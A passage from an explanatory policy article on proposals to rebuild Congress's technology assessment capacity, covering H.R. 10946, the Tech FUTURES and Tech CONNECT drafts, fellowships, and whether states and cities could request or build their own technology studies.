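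The team also shares GAO's political risks, because it can lose its funding in a dispute over GAO as a whole. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to GAO, or $396.5 million, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025). This was a committee proposal, not a final budget, but GAO's head warned that it would mean losing 63 percent of the staff and curtailing spending on science and technology.

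### The October 2026 bill

H.R. 10946 would turn the old office into a Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, is the lead sponsor, joined by three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Representative Sean Casten says he can evaluate energy technology but can't claim the same expertise on cybersecurity or gene editing that spreads through wild populations.

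The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It would also report on scientific and technical trends of national importance. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could work there for up to a year.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), Takano's previous version, shows how the sponsors have tried to fix the demand problem. It has no two-week deadline, but it changes the 1972 law in several ways that would bring in more members:

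- Any member could ask for a study, not only a committee. The board would review the request, and the office would decide whether to do the work and explain its decision.
- As far as practicable, the office would do equal numbers of studies for each party.
- Staff could brief members, talk to them informally and help with the wording of bills without waiting for the board.
- The office would have to publish the findings of every completed study.
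- The board would report each year how many requests members and committees had made, which would show whether anyone was using the office.

The changes closely match Goldman's diagnosis. The equal split between the parties may be the most useful, since members of a minority party could order work before they controlled a committee. But if one party asked for 30 studies and the other for five, the office would have to turn down most of the 30 or abandon the equal split.

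The bill's chances in this Congress are poor. If both chambers haven't passed it by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, it dies and the sponsors have to start again. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one Republican behind that year's version, which died in committee, as did the version in LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2022). Support fell to 31 cosponsors for the 2022 version and 11 for the 2023 version. The new bill started with four cosponsors, though it had only about two months to gather more.

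Funding is a larger obstacle than legislation because the 1972 law still exists. In *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (2024), Takano asked House appropriators for $6 million for the "already authorized" office. Congress could therefore reopen it by funding it, without passing H.R. 10946. The bill doesn't specify an amount, and if Congress passed it without providing money, the office would have a new name but no staff. The House's draft budget for 2020 included $6 million for the office, but the Senate removed it.

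Even $6 million is about an eighth of what the old office cost in today's dollars. Zach Graves, who has co-written proposals to rebuild it, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. A $6 million office might be able to give good answers within two weeks, but it couldn't produce 33 long reports a year.

### Rival proposals

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a federal commission, has published two draft bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write GAO's technology team into law for ten years, after which Congress would have to renew it. It would authorize $13.4 million a year and give the team a separate line in GAO's budget request, making it harder to cut the team's funding unnoticed. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a congressional science and technology adviser with a small office. The speaker of the House and the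 Senate's president pro tempore would pick the adviser from six employees of GAO's team and the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff.

| | Who would run it | Who could ask for work | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Office of Technology (H.R. 10946) | A director, with both parties sharing oversight | Any member or committee, if it follows the 2023 version | None specified |
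| Tech FUTURES Act | GAO's head, who appoints a director | Any member or committee | $13.4 million a year authorized |
| Tech CONNECT Act | An adviser whom congressional leaders appoint for five years | Any member or committee | None specified |

The two drafts could work together, since one protects the analysts and the other helps members find them. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes the adviser's office as a hub for existing resources. In July, the fact sheet still listed the bill as available for introduction in both chambers.

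Tech CONNECT has a weakness on independence because the adviser would have to arrange monthly briefings "with contributions from leaders in technology industries". The adviser could balance the speakers, but members would regularly hear from sellers through the office meant to give them an alternative. Tech FUTURES is stronger here because it promises the analysts complete research independence. However, it would bar visiting fellows from revealing commercially valuable information, and a vendor might argue that this includes its error rates.

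A fourth idea addresses a different problem, how to help Congress adopt AI tools faster. In March, Wilson (2026) asked House appropriators for a Congressional Capacity and Technology Office as part of a set of requests with that aim. The office could make Congress better at buying software without telling members whether somebody else's product works.

### Fellows in Congress

Until Congress funds one of these offices, it gets some of its technical help from fellowships. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices, and Horizon also places them in federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, instead trains staff who already work for members or the administration. It also co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

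Some critics say fellowships like these too often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks they do more good than harm, especially when skilled people stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for staff it could hire itself. The industry also makes its views known through lobbying, on which Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million in 2025. That is slightly more than the old office's annual cost in today's dollars.

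A fellow also serves one member's office and usually writes only for that office, so even good advice from a fellow is less useful to a statehouse than a published report.

### Could a state or city ask for a study?

None of the proposals would let a state or city request work. Under the 2023 bill, the office would take requests from members of Congress, congressional committees, and its own board and director. Both of the biotechnology commission's drafts limit requests to members and committees.

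A city would have to send its questions through its representative in Congress. The council in the rent-assistance example had five weeks, which could be just enough under the rule that the office answer within two. Its statistician might ask what rate of false flags other governments had found in fraud software. But the representative would have to care enough to pass the question on, and the office might be answering hundreds of others. Under the 2023 version, only completed studies must be published, so a useful answer might never reach residents, the losing bidders or the next city with the same question.

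There is little sign that state legislatures used the old office's work. The histories by Goldman, Kohn and Duffany cover committees, directors and budgets in Washington, and none describes a state legislature acting on a report. This is only weak evidence that legislatures didn't use the reports, since all three writers were making a case about Congress. State officials do use outside reports when they find them. For example, New York's technology office cited a University of Michigan report in its study of facial recognition in schools.

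Letting states submit questions to the office would be an easy amendment. The National Conference of State Legislatures could collect questions from its members and send the office a few each year. Congress might object to paying for other governments' research, but states and cities spend a lot of federal money on technology. The sponsors would also benefit from having states and cities as allies. Morgan and a colleague, Jon Peha, wrote in 2003 that Congress was unlikely to rebuild this kind of expertise without outside pressure.

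### What a national report can answer

Gunshot detection is a good test case because more than 100 cities have bought the same product. A national study could have explained why the company and its auditors reported such different accuracy rates, and warned other cities about New York's contract formula. It could also have listed the records police should keep from the first day, which Fayetteville lacked. If one study cost $670,000 and 100 cities split it, each would pay $6,700, less than Durham paid for two weeks of its pilot year.

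A national study couldn't have shown how Durham's own system would perform, since results differ between cities. Durham would also have had to decide for itself whether to spend the money on something else. A national office could explain how to read a vendor's accuracy rate for fraud software, but the city would still have to test the software on its own applicants.

Timing would also limit how much the office could help. A council can use a long report only if it is finished before a contract comes up for review, and the vendor may have changed its software since the researchers studied it. Reports that explain what to measure stay useful longer than reports that rank products.

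The biggest gap may be access to companies' products. The 2023 bill adds no power to examine them, so the office would mostly depend on published research and on what vendors chose to share with its panels. A national office that could test products would help a small city far more than one that summarizes the literature, but none of these proposals would create an office with that power.

### Should states build their own?

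The old office is worth copying more for how Congress governed it than for what it wrote. A board split evenly by party makes it harder for a majority to order convenient findings. Reports that give options instead of recommendations leave the decision to elected members. An office that answers to the legislature has no purchases of its own to defend, unlike the technology agencies in Vermont and Oregon. These rules don't cost much, and a state could apply them to two-page notes. Missouri's fellows already leave recommendations out of theirs.

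Copying the office itself makes less sense. The old office would cost each American about 13 cents a year in today's dollars. At that rate, a state of 6 million people would raise around $800,000, enough for perhaps four analysts. The old office used nearly 150 scientists to produce about 33 reports a year, so four analysts working the same way would finish about one a year. Flanders, which has about as many people, ran its institute with four to six researchers and still closed it.

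The politics would also be harder. In a legislature where one party holds four-fifths of the seats, the majority may see no reason to give the minority half of a board. Part-time members might not use the office enough to defend it. A technology analyst inside an existing fiscal office, as in Oregon, would avoid that problem. Like GAO's team, the analyst could be cut in a fight over the host office, though a state would have trouble writing its budget without its fiscal staff.

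States could also share an office. If all 50 legislatures paid $250,000 a year, they would raise $12.5 million, close to what the Tech FUTURES draft would authorize for GAO's team. The office could take requests directly from statehouses and study subjects Congress has no reason to, such as the conditions in a license plate reader contract. Some states would let the others pay and read the reports for free. Ten large states could cover the full cost at $1.25 million each, and they might do so if they could choose the subjects.
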